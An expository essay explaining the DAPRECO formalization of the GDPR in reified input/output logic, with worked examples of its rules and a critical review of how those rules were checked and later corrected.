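# Leon van der Torre's input/output logic and the DAPRECO formalization of the GDPR

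## The aim of the project and the logic it uses

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the European Union's main law on personal data and has applied since 25 May 2018. The DAPRECO knowledge base is a file of 966 if-then rules that express most of the GDPR in a form computers can read. It came out in 2019 as the main product of the DAPRECO research project, whose name is short for "data protection regulation compliance". Livio Robaldo, Cesare Bartolini, Monica Palmirani, Arianna Rossi, Michele Martoni and Gabriele Lenzini, of the universities of Luxembourg and Bologna, described it in a 2020 article in the *Journal of Logic, Language and Information*. The rules are based on input/output logic, which David Makinson and Leon van der Torre introduced in *Input/Output Logics* (2000).

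Van der Torre, a computer scientist at the University of Luxembourg, is not one of the six people who wrote the DAPRECO article, but he helped develop the logic it uses. He set up the general system with Makinson. In 2004, he and Guido Boella made the first attempt to fit definitions into it as well as duties, since statutes contain both. In 2014, he and Xin Sun worked out several ways of connecting the two in *Combining Constitutive and Regulative Norms in Input/Output Logic*, and the DAPRECO rules follow that paper's version of the logic. Robaldo and Sun then adapted the logic to the wording of real legislation in 2017 by reification, which treats an event or state as a thing with its own name so that other statements can refer to it. Apart from citations, van der Torre appears in the DAPRECO article once, in a footnote that credits a personal communication on a side point about cases where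 a program would have to work out for itself which rules override which.

The rules were meant to help controllers and processors. A controller decides why and how to process someone's data, a processor does the processing on the controller's behalf, and the person the data is about is the data subject. Mistakes can be expensive. In *Formalizing GDPR provisions in reified I/O logic* (the preprint of the article), Robaldo, Bartolini and colleagues cite the 50 million euro fine that the French data protection authority gave Google in January 2019. They want automatic compliance checking, in which a program takes a description of the facts and works out which obligations apply and which have been met or violated. They left out Articles 51 to 76, which deal with the supervisory authorities and the European Data Protection Board, because the rules were meant for controllers and processors.

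The original plan put more weight on security standards. According to the project description on Cyberwatching.eu, a website about European cybersecurity projects, DAPRECO would link provisions of the GDPR to provisions of existing standards. A firm that already followed a standard could then claim a presumption of compliance with the parts of the GDPR that the standard covered, and a regulator could use the same argument when assessing the firm. Finding these links by hand is hard, and harder still because lawyers interpret the same provision differently. The planned links would express formal compliance (meeting the terms of the regulation as written) rather than substantive compliance (meeting the concrete requirements that those terms imply in a given setting). The project's main focus eventually became the rules for the GDPR itself. The article works through one link to a standard and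 presents it as an isolated example.

### Text, vocabulary and rules

Robaldo and colleagues distinguish three layers in software that deals with law. The bottom layer is the legal text, with tags that identify every article and paragraph so that other files can refer to them. For the GDPR, they use an XML format called Akoma Ntoso. The middle layer is an ontology, a formal vocabulary of concepts and the relations between them. Theirs is PrOnto, the Privacy Ontology. The top layer contains the logical rules, stored in LegalRuleML, an XML standard for the logical content of legal texts. Earlier systems such as Eunomos, a legal document manager that Robaldo and van der Torre had both worked on, have only the first two layers. They are good for finding and navigating legislation.

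Two layers are not enough to find a violation. PrOnto gives every act of processing personal data a "lawfulness" attribute that can be true or false, but nothing in PrOnto determines which it is. That requires a conditional rule, for example that processing is lawful if the data subject has consented to it for a specific purpose (Article 6). Finding a violation also requires a rule that makes lawfulness obligatory (Article 5), because a violation is a mismatch between what somebody did and what they had to do in those circumstances, and classifying the people and the data doesn't establish what they had to do. Legal rules also have many exceptions, and OWL 2 DL, the language of PrOnto, has no way of withdrawing a conclusion when an exception applies.

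### Norms as pairs

The third layer therefore needs a logic of rules, which raises an old difficulty. Ordinary logic deals with sentences that are true or false, such as "The processor told the controller about the breach." People can obey or break a norm such as "The processor must tell the controller about breaches", or think it a bad rule, but it makes little sense to call it true. Logicians usually define a valid inference as one that carries truth from premises to conclusion. If norms can't be true, nothing should follow from them, yet lawyers draw conclusions from norms all the time. This problem is called Jørgensen's dilemma, after the Danish philosopher Jørgen Jørgensen, who wrote about it in 1937.

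In *What is Input/Output Logic?*, Makinson and van der Torre (2007) complain that specialists in deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, mostly ignored the distinction between norms and statements that can be true or false. They joined norms with "and", "or" and "not" like any other sentences. Input/output logic instead writes a norm as an ordered pair (a, x), read as "given a, x follows". Although a and x are ordinary sentences, the pair is not, so you can't negate it or ask whether it is true. Work on the logic still starts from these pairs, as in *A Reduction of Input/Output Logics to SAT* (2025).

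A set G of such pairs works like a machine. You put in a set of facts A. Ordinary logic expands A to everything that follows from it, written Cn(A). Every pair whose left side is in Cn(A) then releases its right side, and ordinary logic expands the results once more. In symbols:

out₁(G, A) = Cn(G(Cn(A)))

Logic does the clerical work at both ends, and the norms in the middle come from whoever made the law. Another way to reach the same outputs is to derive new pairs from old ones, and the choice of derivation rules decides how much the machine produces. Four of them matter most here:

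- **SI** (strengthening the input): from (a, x) to (b, x), whenever a follows from b. A duty that applies to data breaches applies to data breaches on a Sunday.
- **AND**: from (a, x) and (a, y) to (a, x ∧ y). Two duties in the same situation add up to a joint one.
- **CT** (cumulative transitivity): from (a, x) and (a ∧ x, y) to (a, y). An output can serve as input for the next rule.
- **ID** (identity): from nothing to (a, a). Whatever goes in also comes out.

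The simple machine above uses the rules SI, AND and WO, which lets you weaken an output to anything that follows from it. Adding CT makes its outputs reusable as inputs and gives the logic called out₃. Adding ID as well gives out₃⁺, the "throughput" version.

Another rule in the literature, OR, derives (a ∨ b, x) from (a, x) and (b, x). Robaldo and colleagues reject it on legal grounds. Suppose killing a dog and robbing a bank each carry two years in prison, and John did one of them, but nobody can find out which. With OR, John goes to prison. Robaldo and colleagues think the law requires concrete evidence of what he did before either penalty applies, so the DAPRECO logic omits OR.

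CT also causes problems. Suppose you ought to exercise hard every day, and if you exercise hard every day, you ought to eat heartily. By CT, you ought to eat heartily even if you don't exercise. Sun and van der Torre give a commercial example. A seller who receives an order must deliver the goods, and a customer who has ordered and received the goods must pay. By CT, the customer must pay as soon as the seller receives the order, even if the goods never arrive.

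In 2014, Xavier Parent and van der Torre proposed fixing this with a rule called aggregative cumulative transitivity (ACT). It starts from the same two pairs as CT but keeps the first output along with the second, so the new pair is (a, x ∧ y) instead of (a, y). In the example, it follows only that you ought to both exercise and eat heartily. WO must also be replaced, because it would let you drop exercise from that obligation and keep only the meal. The new rule, EQ, only lets you swap an output for a logically equivalent one. DAPRECO uses ACT and EQ.

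### Definitions first, duties second

Legal texts contain two kinds of conditional. A regulative rule makes something obligatory or permitted in given circumstances. A constitutive rule makes one thing count as another, as when consent makes processing lawful. The philosopher John Searle illustrated the difference with table manners, which regulate eating that would happen anyway, and the rules of chess, without which the game would not exist.

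In *Constitutive Norms in the Design of Normative Multiagent Systems*, Boella and van der Torre use the example of a fenced field to show why constitutive rules are useful. A legal code could forbid people to enter fenced fields, or it could include a rule that a fenced field counts as property and forbid trespass on property. The same acts violate both codes. If the legislator later wants to exempt fields by the river, the second code needs only one new rule about what counts as property, and the rules that mention property can stay as they are. The drawback is that the legislator has to write more rules.

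DAPRECO keeps three sets of pairs: C for constitutive rules, O for obligations and P for permissions. The facts first go into C, and its output, the "institutional facts," then goes into O and P. Boella and van der Torre's 2004 version treated the legal system as an agent that had constitutive rules as its beliefs and regulative rules as its goals, and that played games with other agents. Robaldo and colleagues found this too complex for their purposes and used Sun and van der Torre's simpler design.

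ID holds only in the first stage, and is included because some obligations depend directly on plain facts. An abstract example from Sun and van der Torre has facts a and b, one constitutive rule (b, p) and two obligations, (a, x) and (p, y). Without ID, the first stage passes only p to the second, which yields y but not x, because x requires a. With ID, the second stage receives a, b and p and yields both x and y.

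Boella and van der Torre, correcting their own earlier paper, came to see ID as undesirable for constitutive rules because it makes every fact count as itself, and a brute fact is not a legal category. Sun and van der Torre give the example of a bicycle, which may be a vehicle in the everyday sense but not in the legal one. If the everyday term "vehicle" passes unchanged into the legal stage, the person writing the rules needs a second term for the legal concept. Sun and van der Torre still think throughput works better in many common examples. This drawback seems tolerable for the GDPR, because most of the vocabulary ("controller", "personal data") is already legal. But whoever enters "personal data" in the description of the facts has made a legal judgement before the program starts.

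Applying ID to obligations would be absurd, because it would put (a, a) into O for every a and so make everything that happens obligatory. For example, if a hacker copied the customer list, then a hacker ought to have copied it. The preprint at one point lists ID among the axioms for both stages, but this is a slip, as the next sentence restricts ID to the constitutive rules.

Robaldo and colleagues also seem to claim too much in the preprint when they write that, because ACT holds in both stages, the whole is equivalent to a system that feeds its final output back in at the start. Sun and van der Torre showed that each stage can satisfy ACT even when the combination does not, so they had to define a separate arrangement with an explicit loop. In their page-layout example, an A4 sheet counts as standard size, standard size requires a text area of 25 by 15 cm, a text area of that size counts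 as standard, and a standard text area requires references in 10-point type. Without the loop, the chain stops at the duty about the text area, because that duty never gets back to the constitutive rules. The same would happen with the GDPR wherever fulfilling one duty counts as something that triggers another.

### Finding a violation

A small case shows the two stages at work. A cloud company stores customer records for a shop, so the shop is the controller and the cloud company its processor. Let the letters stand for the following:

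- a: somebody has got into the records without authorisation, and the cloud company knows it.
- b: the cloud company is aware of a personal data breach.
- e: the cloud company notifies the shop without undue delay.

The constitutive rule is (a, b). The obligation is (b, e), which is roughly Article 33(2) of the GDPR. The facts are a, that there was an intrusion and the company knew, and ¬e, that the company did not tell the shop in time.

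1. The first stage receives a and ¬e. The pair (a, b) releases b, and ID passes the two original facts through. The institutional facts are a, b and ¬e.
2. The second stage receives all three. Since b matches the left side of (b, e), that pair releases e, which goes on the list of obligations. ID does not apply here, so nothing else joins it.
3. The program compares the obligations with the original facts. The list of obligations contains e, the facts contain ¬e, and the two are inconsistent. The company has violated (b, e).

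Getting e in the second step means that the company had to notify the shop, not that it did. If the norm were an ordinary implication, b → e, the facts b and ¬e would contradict it, and classical logic lets you derive anything from a contradiction. With a pair, the facts remain consistent with one another, and the conflict is between what happened and what should have happened. If ID were used in the second stage, ¬e would become obligatory along with e, so the company would have a duty to notify the shop and a duty not to.

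Without the rule (a, b), the test finds no violation, because nothing connects the intrusion to the legal term "personal data breach". The result therefore depends heavily on the constitutive rules, and lawyers could well disagree about this one. If the rule is kept but ¬e is removed, the facts no longer include whether the company sent a notification. The logic still derives the obligation e, but the test finds no violation, because having no record of a notice is different from having a record that nobody sent one. Somebody therefore has to enter omissions as well as acts. The test also doesn't determine what the company still owes the shop after failing to notify it in time, which requires extra machinery for contrary-to-duty reasoning.

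## Turning a GDPR provision into rules

In the cloud company example, each letter stood for a whole sentence. This works for one company and one breach, but a GDPR provision covers every controller and every data subject, and both sides of a rule have to refer to the same ones. If a is "the controller attaches an icon" and b is "the icon is machine-readable", the pair (a, b) doesn't show that both sentences are about the same icon. In *Reified Input/Output logic*, Robaldo and Sun (2017) saw this as the main limitation of earlier input/output logics for their purposes. They kept the pairs but replaced the letters with statements from a logic by the computational linguist Jerry Hobbs, which relies heavily on reification.

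### Names for events

Take the sentence "John wishes to be blond." One way to write it is wish(John, blond(John)), which puts one statement inside another. Reification gives each of the two states a name instead. Let b be John's being blond, w his wishing for it, and t a time:

RexistAtTime(w, t) ∧ wish′(w, John, b) ∧ blond′(b, John)

The prime marks a version of a predicate with an extra first argument that names the event or state. While blond(John) means that John is blond, blond′(b, John) only identifies b as the state of John's being blond. RexistAtTime adds that something really exists at a given time. The formula applies it to w but not to b, so John really has the wish and may or may not be blond. The time matters because infringements from before the GDPR applied fall under the laws it replaced, so every time in the DAPRECO rules is on or after the GDPR's start date.

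The formula is also flat, meaning that it joins simple statements with "and" and puts none inside another. Robaldo and Sun preferred this for linguistic reasons. In "Reimbursement may be obtained, but it could take some months", the word "it" refers to the obtaining, which is easy to express if the obtaining has a name. Nested formulas also force an order on things that may have none. If a student is eligible when "the parents" earn less than 20,000 euros, a nested formula tends to test each parent's income separately, although the rule probably means their joint income.

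They also had practical reasons. Legislation is huge, and they wanted lawyers with little training in logic to be able to help write the rules. Flat lists are easier to read, and a program can draw inferences from the lists themselves only by joining statements or taking them apart.

Keeping the formulas flat moves the difficulty into the vocabulary. Even "not" becomes an ordinary predicate. The formula not′(e, f) relates two states, and a separate definition adds that if e really exists at some time, f does not. Logicians call the definitions the TBox and the statements that use them the ABox. Words from the law also need definitions, and these are harder to write. For example, one EU directive requires a lawyer who "wishes to practise" in another member state to register there. Robaldo and Sun point out that, on a literal reading, an unregistered lawyer who merely tells some friends about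 such a wish has already broken the rule. The flat formula uses the predicate "wish" without defining it, so somebody still has to work out what counts as wishing.

### One paragraph, two rules

Article 12(7) of the GDPR is about the information that controllers must give to data subjects. They may combine it with standardised icons that give an overview of the processing, and any icons that they present electronically must be machine-readable. Robaldo and colleagues turn this into one permission and one obligation. Both start with the same block of conditions, which also appears in many of their other rules. Let Setting stand for this block:

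- w is a data subject, and z is personal data about w.
- y is the controller of z.
- x is a processor that y has nominated.
- p is the processing of z by x, which really takes place at time t.

Let R(n) be short for RexistAtTime(n, t), and R(n, a) mean that both n and a really exist at t. The permission is then:

(Setting ∧ R(n) ∧ Communicate′(n, y, w, i), R(a) ∧ AttachTo′(a, y, c, n) ∧ Icon(c)) ∈ P

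Here n is the controller's act of communicating information i to the data subject, and a is the controller's act of attaching c, an icon, to that communication. The rule therefore means that a controller who communicates something to a data subject may attach an icon to it. The obligation is longer:

(Setting ∧ R(n, a, l) ∧ Communicate′(n, y, w, i) ∧ AttachTo′(a, y, c, n) ∧ Icon(c) ∧ electronicForm′(l, c), R(m) ∧ machineReadableness′(m, c)) ∈ O

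The new symbols are l, which means that the icon is in electronic form, and m, which means that it is machine-readable. Attaching an icon, which the permission allowed, is now one of the conditions, because the duty arises only once the controller has done so. Since c occurs on both sides, the duty concerns that same icon, which a pair of plain letters could not express.

The permission in the rule covers any icon and any information, whereas Article 12(7) concerns only standardised icons and the information due under Articles 13 and 14. The difference probably does little harm, since nobody needs special permission to put an icon on a letter, but it shows that a formula can leave out much of a provision and still resemble it.

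LegalRuleML then links the rules to the text. One tag gives the paragraph's Akoma Ntoso identifier a short key, and another links that key to a group of statements containing both rules, so a user can go from the paragraph to the rules or back. Each predicate also has an address in one of three vocabularies. PrOnto supplies Communicate and the terms for the people and the data, while RexistAtTime comes from a small vocabulary for the logic itself. Icon, AttachTo, electronicForm and machineReadableness come from a third vocabulary, which the project made for concepts that PrOnto lacks.

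LegalRuleML has separate tags for rules that prescribe and rules that define, but the DAPRECO file puts every rule, including obligations, in the tag for definitions. A separate "context" entry records whether the rule belongs to C, O or P, so general LegalRuleML software could misread the file if it relied on the tags alone. LegalRuleML was also not yet a finished standard when the rules came out. OASIS published its *LegalRuleML Core Specification Version 1.0* about two years later, in 2021.

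### Consent from children

Exceptions are harder to encode. Under Article 5(1)(a), processing must be lawful, and under Article 6(1)(a), the data subject's consent can make it lawful. Article 8(1) restricts this for online services offered directly to children. If the child is under 16, consent is valid only if someone with parental responsibility gives or authorises it. Member states may lower the age limit, but not below 13.

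With shortened names, the rules look like this:

| Source | If | Then | Set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 5(1)(a) | Setting | R(l) ∧ lawfulness′(l, p) | O |
| Article 6(1)(a) | Setting ∧ consent(w, p) ∧ naf(tooYoung(p)) | R(l) ∧ lawfulness′(l, p) | C |
| Article 8(1), exception | Setting ∧ ageOf(w) < minAge(p) | tooYoung(p) | C |
| Article 8(1), default age | naf(nationalAge(p)) | minAge(p) = 16 | C |
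| National law | Setting ∧ MemberState(y) = France | nationalAge(p) ∧ minAge(p) = 14 | C |

The symbols are:

- l: the lawfulness of the processing p.
- consent(w, p): w has consented to the purpose of p. The full rule spells this out in several statements.
- tooYoung(p): the exception for children applies to p.
- minAge(p): the lowest age at which somebody can consent to p.
- nationalAge(p): a national age limit replaces the default for p.
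- naf: negation as failure.

The rules for Articles 5 and 6 have the same right side but belong to different sets. In O, the right side means that the processing must be lawful, and in C, that it is lawful.

Ordinary negation, ¬A, holds when a program can derive that A is false, while negation as failure, naf(A), holds whenever the program can't derive A, even if nothing is known about A. With ordinary negation, somebody would have to record for every adult customer that the exception for children does not apply. This way of handling exceptions comes from the computer scientist John McCarthy's work on default reasoning, which Robaldo and Sun explain with birds. Birds fly if it is normal to assume so, and penguins are not normal in this respect, so the general rule doesn't have to change. Because naf contains another statement, the rules that use it have one level of nesting and are not completely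 flat.

Suppose a 15-year-old consents to a video site's use of her viewing history for recommendations. The site is the controller, and it has nominated a hosting company as its processor. If the site is in a country that has kept the default age, the rules work as follows:

1. Nothing yields nationalAge(p), so naf(nationalAge(p)) holds and the minimum age is 16.
2. Since 15 is less than 16, the exception rule yields tooYoung(p).
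3. This makes naf(tooYoung(p)) fail. The consent rule does not apply, and the girl's consent does not make the processing lawful.
4. The rule for Article 5 still requires the processing to be lawful.

Now suppose the site is in France, for which Robaldo and colleagues assume an age limit of 14 for the sake of the example:

1. The national rule yields nationalAge(p) and a minimum age of 14. The default rule no longer applies.
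2. Since 15 is not less than 14, nothing yields tooYoung(p).
3. The condition naf(tooYoung(p)) therefore holds, and the consent rule makes the processing lawful.
4. The rule for Article 5 requires lawfulness, and the site has met that duty.

In the case with the default age, the program shows neither that the processing is lawful nor that it is unlawful. This is reasonable up to a point, because a parent might have consented or another ground in Article 6 might apply. But under Article 6, processing is unlawful if no ground applies, and the consent rule doesn't express this. To report a violation, a program would need a rule that does, and it would have to compare duties with derived facts as well as the original ones.

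The national rule needs both parts of its right side. *The DAPRECO knowledge base* (Robaldo, Bartolini and Lenzini, 2020), a shorter conference paper, contains a version that sets the age to 14 but leaves out nationalAge(p). The default rule therefore still applies, so the minimum age is both 14 and 16. A program could use the 16 to block the girl's consent in France as well.

The order in which a program applies the rules matters too. If it tried the default rule before the national one, it would find no national age and settle on 16 too early. In a later paper, *Deontic Logic Reified*, Robaldo gives two reasons to abandon negation as failure: it depends on order in this way, and lawyers find it hard to use. His newer system lets them simply record which norm overrides which. He tried it on the DAPRECO rules for Chapter II of the GDPR, which includes Articles 5, 6 and 8.

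Two legal choices in these rules are also questionable. Article 8(1) covers only online services, but the printed exception does not mention them, so it would also block a 15-year-old's consent to something offline, such as a sports club's membership list. The national rule applies the age limit of the controller's country, so a French teenager using a site based in another member state would be subject to that state's limit. The text of Article 8(1) leaves open whether the site's country or the child's should count.

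### A duty that depends on another duty

Article 17(1) requires controllers to erase personal data in certain circumstances. If a controller must erase data it has made public, Article 17(2) also requires it to take reasonable steps to tell the data's other controllers that the data subject wants links and copies erased too. This duty to inform depends on the obligation to erase the data, whether or not the controller has erased anything yet.

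Ordinary input/output logic cannot express this condition. The second of its two stages produces the obligations, and no rule can take "y has an obligation" as an input. Chaining the duties with ACT doesn't help, because ACT passes on the content of a duty (the erasure) and not the fact that somebody has it.

Robaldo and colleagues reify the duty itself. The statement Obliged′(o, t, y, r) means that o is the state of y's having a duty, at time t, to bring r about. To produce such states, each obligation gets a companion rule in C with the same left side. If G stands for the circumstances in which a controller must erase data, Article 17(1) needs this pair of rules:

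- (G, R(r)) ∈ O: in these circumstances, the erasure r must happen.
- (G, Obliged′(o, t, y, r)) ∈ C: in these circumstances, y counts as having a duty to bring about r.

The companion belongs to the first stage, so its output is available by the time the second stage starts. The rule for Article 17(2) can then use it. In outline:

(R(o) ∧ Obliged′(o, t, y, r) ∧ Delete′(r, w, z) ∧ public(z) ∧ Controller(v, copyOf(z)), R(n) ∧ Communicate′(n, y, v, s) ∧ Delete′(s, w, copyOf(z)) ∧ reasonable(n)) ∈ O

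Here z is the data that y has made public, and v is another controller, who has a copy. In the act n, which may take place at t or later, y tells v about s, the deletion that w has requested of v's copy. The predicate "reasonable" replaces the provision's wording about available technology and cost, and courts must decide what it requires.

The predicate Delete′(r, w, z) causes problems in the printed formula. In most of the other predicates, the first participant listed is the person who acts, so this one should mean that the data subject w deletes the data. Robaldo and colleagues read r as the fact that w has requested deletion, but then the controller's duty is to bring about a request, whereas Article 17(1) requires an erasure. Separate predicates for the request and the erasure would make the formula clearer.

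The rule for Article 17(2) could instead have repeated all the conditions of Article 17(1). That would avoid the new predicate, but the rule would be long, and any change to the conditions for erasure would have to be made in both rules. Companion rules have a milder version of this drawback, because anyone who adds an exception to an obligation must also add it to the companion. They are most useful for general rules. Robaldo and colleagues give the example of a secretary who must write down all of a manager's duties. Without Obliged, this would take a separate rule for each duty.

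### The finished file

The 966 rules consist of 271 obligations, 76 permissions and 619 constitutive rules. They cover the GDPR except for Articles 51 to 76. A paragraph of the GDPR can have several rules, as Article 12(7) does. All the rules are in DAPRECO's public GitHub repository.

Companion rules account for much of the imbalance. Robaldo and colleagues write that every obligation and permission needs one, although duties that depend on other duties are rare. If they followed this throughout, 347 of the constitutive rules are companions and the other 272 serve other purposes, such as defining when processing is lawful.

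The numbers also complicate the argument for flat rules. Robaldo and Sun expected the TBox, where the difficulty lies, to be much smaller than the ABox. But they counted constitutive rules as part of the TBox, and on that count the TBox makes up almost two thirds of the file. The DAPRECO article moves constitutive rules to the ABox, leaving mainly PrOnto and the definitions of words like "not" and "or" in the TBox. This is reasonable for the companions, which are as simple as the obligations they copy, but less convincing for a rule that settles what counts as lawful processing, since such a rule is as much a definition as anything in PrOnto.

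Robaldo, the first author, wrote the rules in about four months, or roughly eight a day including weekends. He used a JavaScript editor made for the project, which loads the Akoma Ntoso text and the list of predicates. The user selects a passage, chooses the predicates one at a time and fills in their arguments. The user also marks which side of the rule each predicate belongs to and whether the rule is an obligation, a permission or a definition. The editor then writes the LegalRuleML and adds the links to the text and the vocabularies.

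Robaldo and colleagues present this speed as evidence that flat rules make large collections practical. It is good evidence that they do so for an expert like Robaldo, who had helped design the logic, but weaker evidence that they do so for the lawyers who were supposed to be able to join in. One person working at that pace will also make mistakes, and some later came to light.

### Controllers without a processor

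The Setting block, which appears in the printed rules for Articles 5, 6, 8 and 12, requires a processor that the controller has nominated. But many controllers process data themselves. Privacy World, a law-firm blog, summarises draft guidelines from the European Data Protection Board under which a processor must be a separate entity from the controller, so a company that uses its own employees to process data has no processor.

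Read literally, the printed rules don't apply to a shop that keeps its customer list on its own computer. The duty to process data lawfully arises only if there is a nominated processor, and the shop has none. A program that used only these rules would therefore report no violation, whatever the shop did with the list. Consent could not make the processing lawful under these rules either. Robaldo and colleagues do not explain why they included the processor condition.

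A user could get around this by entering the shop as its own processor, since the printed rules don't require the two to be different. The rules for Articles 5 and 6 would then work, but the rules meant for separate processors would also apply to the shop, and under Article 33(2) it would have to notify itself of data breaches. A better repair would use constitutive rules, as in the fenced field example, to make processing by the controller and processing by its processor both count as "processing for the controller". The general duties could use that term, and the nominated processor would then appear only in the rules about processors.

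## Checking that the rules say what the law says

A data protection lawyer would probably notice that a rule meant for all controllers wrongly requires a processor, but only if the lawyer could read the rule. In *An Interdisciplinary Methodology to Validate Formal Representations of Legal Text*, Bartolini, Lenzini and Santos (2018) looked for a way to let lawyers read and check such rules. Cesare Bartolini and Gabriele Lenzini also co-authored DAPRECO, and Cristiana Santos worked at the law school of the University of Minho in Portugal.

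They argue that anyone who turns a law into formulas also interprets it, sometimes without realising it. The modeller has to decide whether a word stands for a legal concept, what to call that concept, and whether a sentence creates an obligation, a permission or a prohibition. These are partly legal decisions, and a notation that only specialists can read hides them from the lawyers who might disagree.

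Even computer scientists needed the modeller to explain the formulas several times. Legal experts who tried to read the LegalRuleML file named six obstacles:

- A formula has little structure and many variables that refer to one another, so the reader has to keep moving up and down the file.
- Some names refer to concepts in PrOnto and others to operators of the logic.
- The names of predicates and their arguments follow no clear strategy.
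- The formula itself doesn't show whether it is an obligation, a permission or a definition.
- Negation takes two predicates, one that describes something positively and one that negates it.
- Each duty appears in two almost identical formulas, the obligation and its companion rule.

The last two obstacles come from keeping the formulas flat, which was supposed to make them easier for lawyers.

### A readable version

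Bartolini and colleagues translated the rules in two steps. First, a program turns the XML into structured English. It labels each rule as an obligation, a permission or a definition, rewrites negations as ordinary negative sentences, and merges an obligation with its companion. The result is still hard to read. For example, Article 7(1) of the GDPR requires a controller that relies on consent to be able to demonstrate that the data subject gave it. The program's version of the rule includes lines like "Purpose (:epu) is AuthorizedBy (:eau) Consent (:c)".

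In the second step, a person turns this into a table with rows for the premise, the conclusion, the kind of rule, the concepts the formula shares with the article, the concepts it adds, and the overall meaning. The last row for Article 7(1) is one long sentence ending "the controller is obliged to able to demonstrate that 'data subject gave consent'".

Legal evaluators could then use the table to answer five questions:

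1. Is the formula the same kind of rule as the article?
2. Does it capture all the relevant concepts that the article mentions?
3. Does it capture the relevant concepts that the article leaves implicit?
4. Is its meaning complete, and if not, what is missing?
5. Is its meaning consistent with the article, and if not, what is wrong?

### Four readers and two provisions

Before asking these questions, Bartolini and colleagues tested whether lawyers could understand the translations at all. They recruited four legal evaluators, two of whom knew deontic logic. The evaluators looked at the rules for Articles 5(1)(a) and 7(1) in three formats and answered seven yes/no questions, such as whether they could identify the premise and whether they understood what the formula meant. The percentages show how far they agreed on "yes" or "no":

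| Format | All evaluators | Evaluators without logic |
|---|---|---|
| LegalRuleML with comments | 60.6% no | 100% no |
| Program's translation | 40.9% yes, 59.1% no | 45.5% yes, 54.5% no |
| Handmade table | 97.7% yes | 95.5% yes |

The handmade table clearly did best, but the percentages are weaker evidence than they seem, because the test asked the evaluators whether they understood the formula and didn't check that they did. The table for Article 7(1) also copies its premise and conclusion from the article, so a lawyer could identify both without learning anything about the formula. The program's translation puts the processing and the giving of consent at the same moment, t1. The table leaves out time, so a lawyer who relied on it could not have found a mistake in the timing.

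The legal check followed in 2019. The team put a revised list of six questions about the same two provisions to four jurists who knew data protection law. All four agreed that the formulas were the right kinds of rule and captured the important concepts and relations. Several comments were about repetition and awkward wording. One jurist thought the controller and the processor had swapped roles. The team suspected the amount of information in the table had confused the jurist. But the jurist may have noticed a real problem, because Article 7(1) mentions only the controller, while the formula has a processor do the processing.

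The two provisions are a tiny part of the file, and the team left the rest for future work. Checking everything this way would be slow, because somebody has to finish each table by hand.

### Article 7(1) in a temporal logic

Hublet, Kvamme and Krstić of ETH Zürich later tested the rules by a different method in *Towards an Enforceable GDPR Specification* (2024). They wanted rules that one program could enforce on another running program, and they started from DAPRECO. They converted all 966 formulas into metric first-order temporal logic, whose formulas describe which sequences of timestamped events are acceptable. For example, ONCE A means that A is true now or was true earlier.

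The conversion turned the input/output pairs into ordinary implications. Implications caused a contradiction in the cloud company example, but they don't here because the formulas are no longer included among the facts. They state the conditions that an acceptable record of events must meet, and a record that doesn't meet them is a violation.

A bigger difficulty was that Hublet and colleagues found no formal semantics (an exact definition of when each formula is true) for parts of the DAPRECO logic, especially reification. They reconstructed one from descriptions in earlier papers, so a fault in a converted formula could come from their reconstruction. For Article 7(1), the original formula is in print, and readers can compare it with the converted one.

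They chose Article 7(1) as their worked example because legal experts had already checked it. With Setting and R as in the earlier rules, and without the labels for consent and purpose, the DAPRECO rule is:

(Setting ∧ R(h, u) ∧ GiveConsent′(h, w, c) ∧ isBasedOn(p, q) ∧ AuthorizedBy′(u, q, c), R(b) ∧ AbleTo′(b, y, d) ∧ Demonstrate′(d, y, h)) ∈ O

The new symbols are:

- h: the data subject w gives consent c.
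- q: the purpose of the processing p.
- u: the consent c authorises the purpose q.
- d: the controller y demonstrates h.
- b: y is able to do d.

Hublet and colleagues first tried to establish what the predicates mean. They found no documentation, so they had to infer the meanings from how the rules use them. GiveConsent was fairly clear, but isBasedOn and AuthorizedBy were not.

They then objected that the rule confuses consent with purpose. A purpose is what the processing is for, such as delivering a parcel, while consent is one of the legal grounds that can justify the processing. Article 7(1) is about processing based on consent, but in the DAPRECO rule the processing is based on a purpose, and consent authorises that purpose.

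This can change the result. Suppose a shop uses a customer's address to deliver an order, and its legal ground is the contract of sale. The customer has also ticked a box agreeing to this use of the address. Under the DAPRECO rule, the shop must be able to prove the consent, although it doesn't rely on it. Article 7(1) would not require this. Hublet and colleagues suggest that the rule may have been written this way to stay consistent with PrOnto, which already had isBasedOn.

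They also noticed that GiveConsent doesn't record who receives the consent. Their replacement predicates are:

- isBasedOn(p, h): the processing p is based on the act of consent h.
- GiveConsent(h, w, x, q): in the act h, w allows x to use w's data for the purpose q.
- hasPurpose(p, q): the purpose of p is q.

The next objection concerns time. In the DAPRECO rule, the processing and the giving of consent both have to exist at t. Suppose a reader agrees to a newsletter on Monday and the publisher sends it on Friday. On Friday the publisher is processing the reader's email address, but nobody is giving consent. Read literally, the rule does not apply, and the publisher has no duty to be able to prove anything. Hublet and colleagues corrected this by putting ONCE in front of GiveConsent, so that earlier consent counts. They also added explicit "for all" quantifiers for h and y, which the original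 leaves implicit. In outline, their final version is:

ALWAYS, for all h and y: (Setting ∧ isBasedOn(p, h) ∧ ONCE GiveConsent(h, w, x, q) ∧ hasPurpose(p, q)) → (AbleTo(b, y, d) ∧ Demonstrate(d, y, h))

They similarly examined the other provisions that DAPRECO covers in Articles 5, 6, 7, 11, 12, 13 and 17. They report many problems with unclear predicates, time, unused variables and general lack of clarity, but give no count. They think the earlier legal check missed such problems because nobody had documented the predicates and because the treatment of time was too complex even for experts. For Article 7(1), the reason may be simpler, since the handmade table left out the time.

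Hublet and colleagues propose pairing a technical expert with a legal expert, but they did not involve any legal experts in their own work. Their corrected rule has problems that a lawyer might have caught. They added the variable x to show who receives the consent, but in this rule x stands for the processor, whereas people normally consent to processing by a controller. They also kept the condition that the controller has nominated a processor, so the rule still does not cover a publisher that sends its own newsletter. Their objections to the DAPRECO rule are mostly convincing, but their version is not a reliable replacement.

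### Consent as an act or a state

The timing objection matters even more for the printed rule for Article 6(1)(a), which also uses one time variable for the processing and the consent. If consent is a momentary act, the rule makes processing lawful only at the moment somebody clicks "I agree", so a click on Monday would not make it lawful to send the newsletter on Friday.

One possible defence is that h is a lasting state rather than an act. The state would begin when the reader agrees and end when the reader withdraws consent, so it would still exist on Friday and both rules would apply as intended. If the reader withdrew consent on Wednesday, the state would be over by Friday, and the rule for Article 6(1)(a) would rightly no longer make the processing lawful. Just adding ONCE to that rule would get this case wrong, because the reader did once consent.

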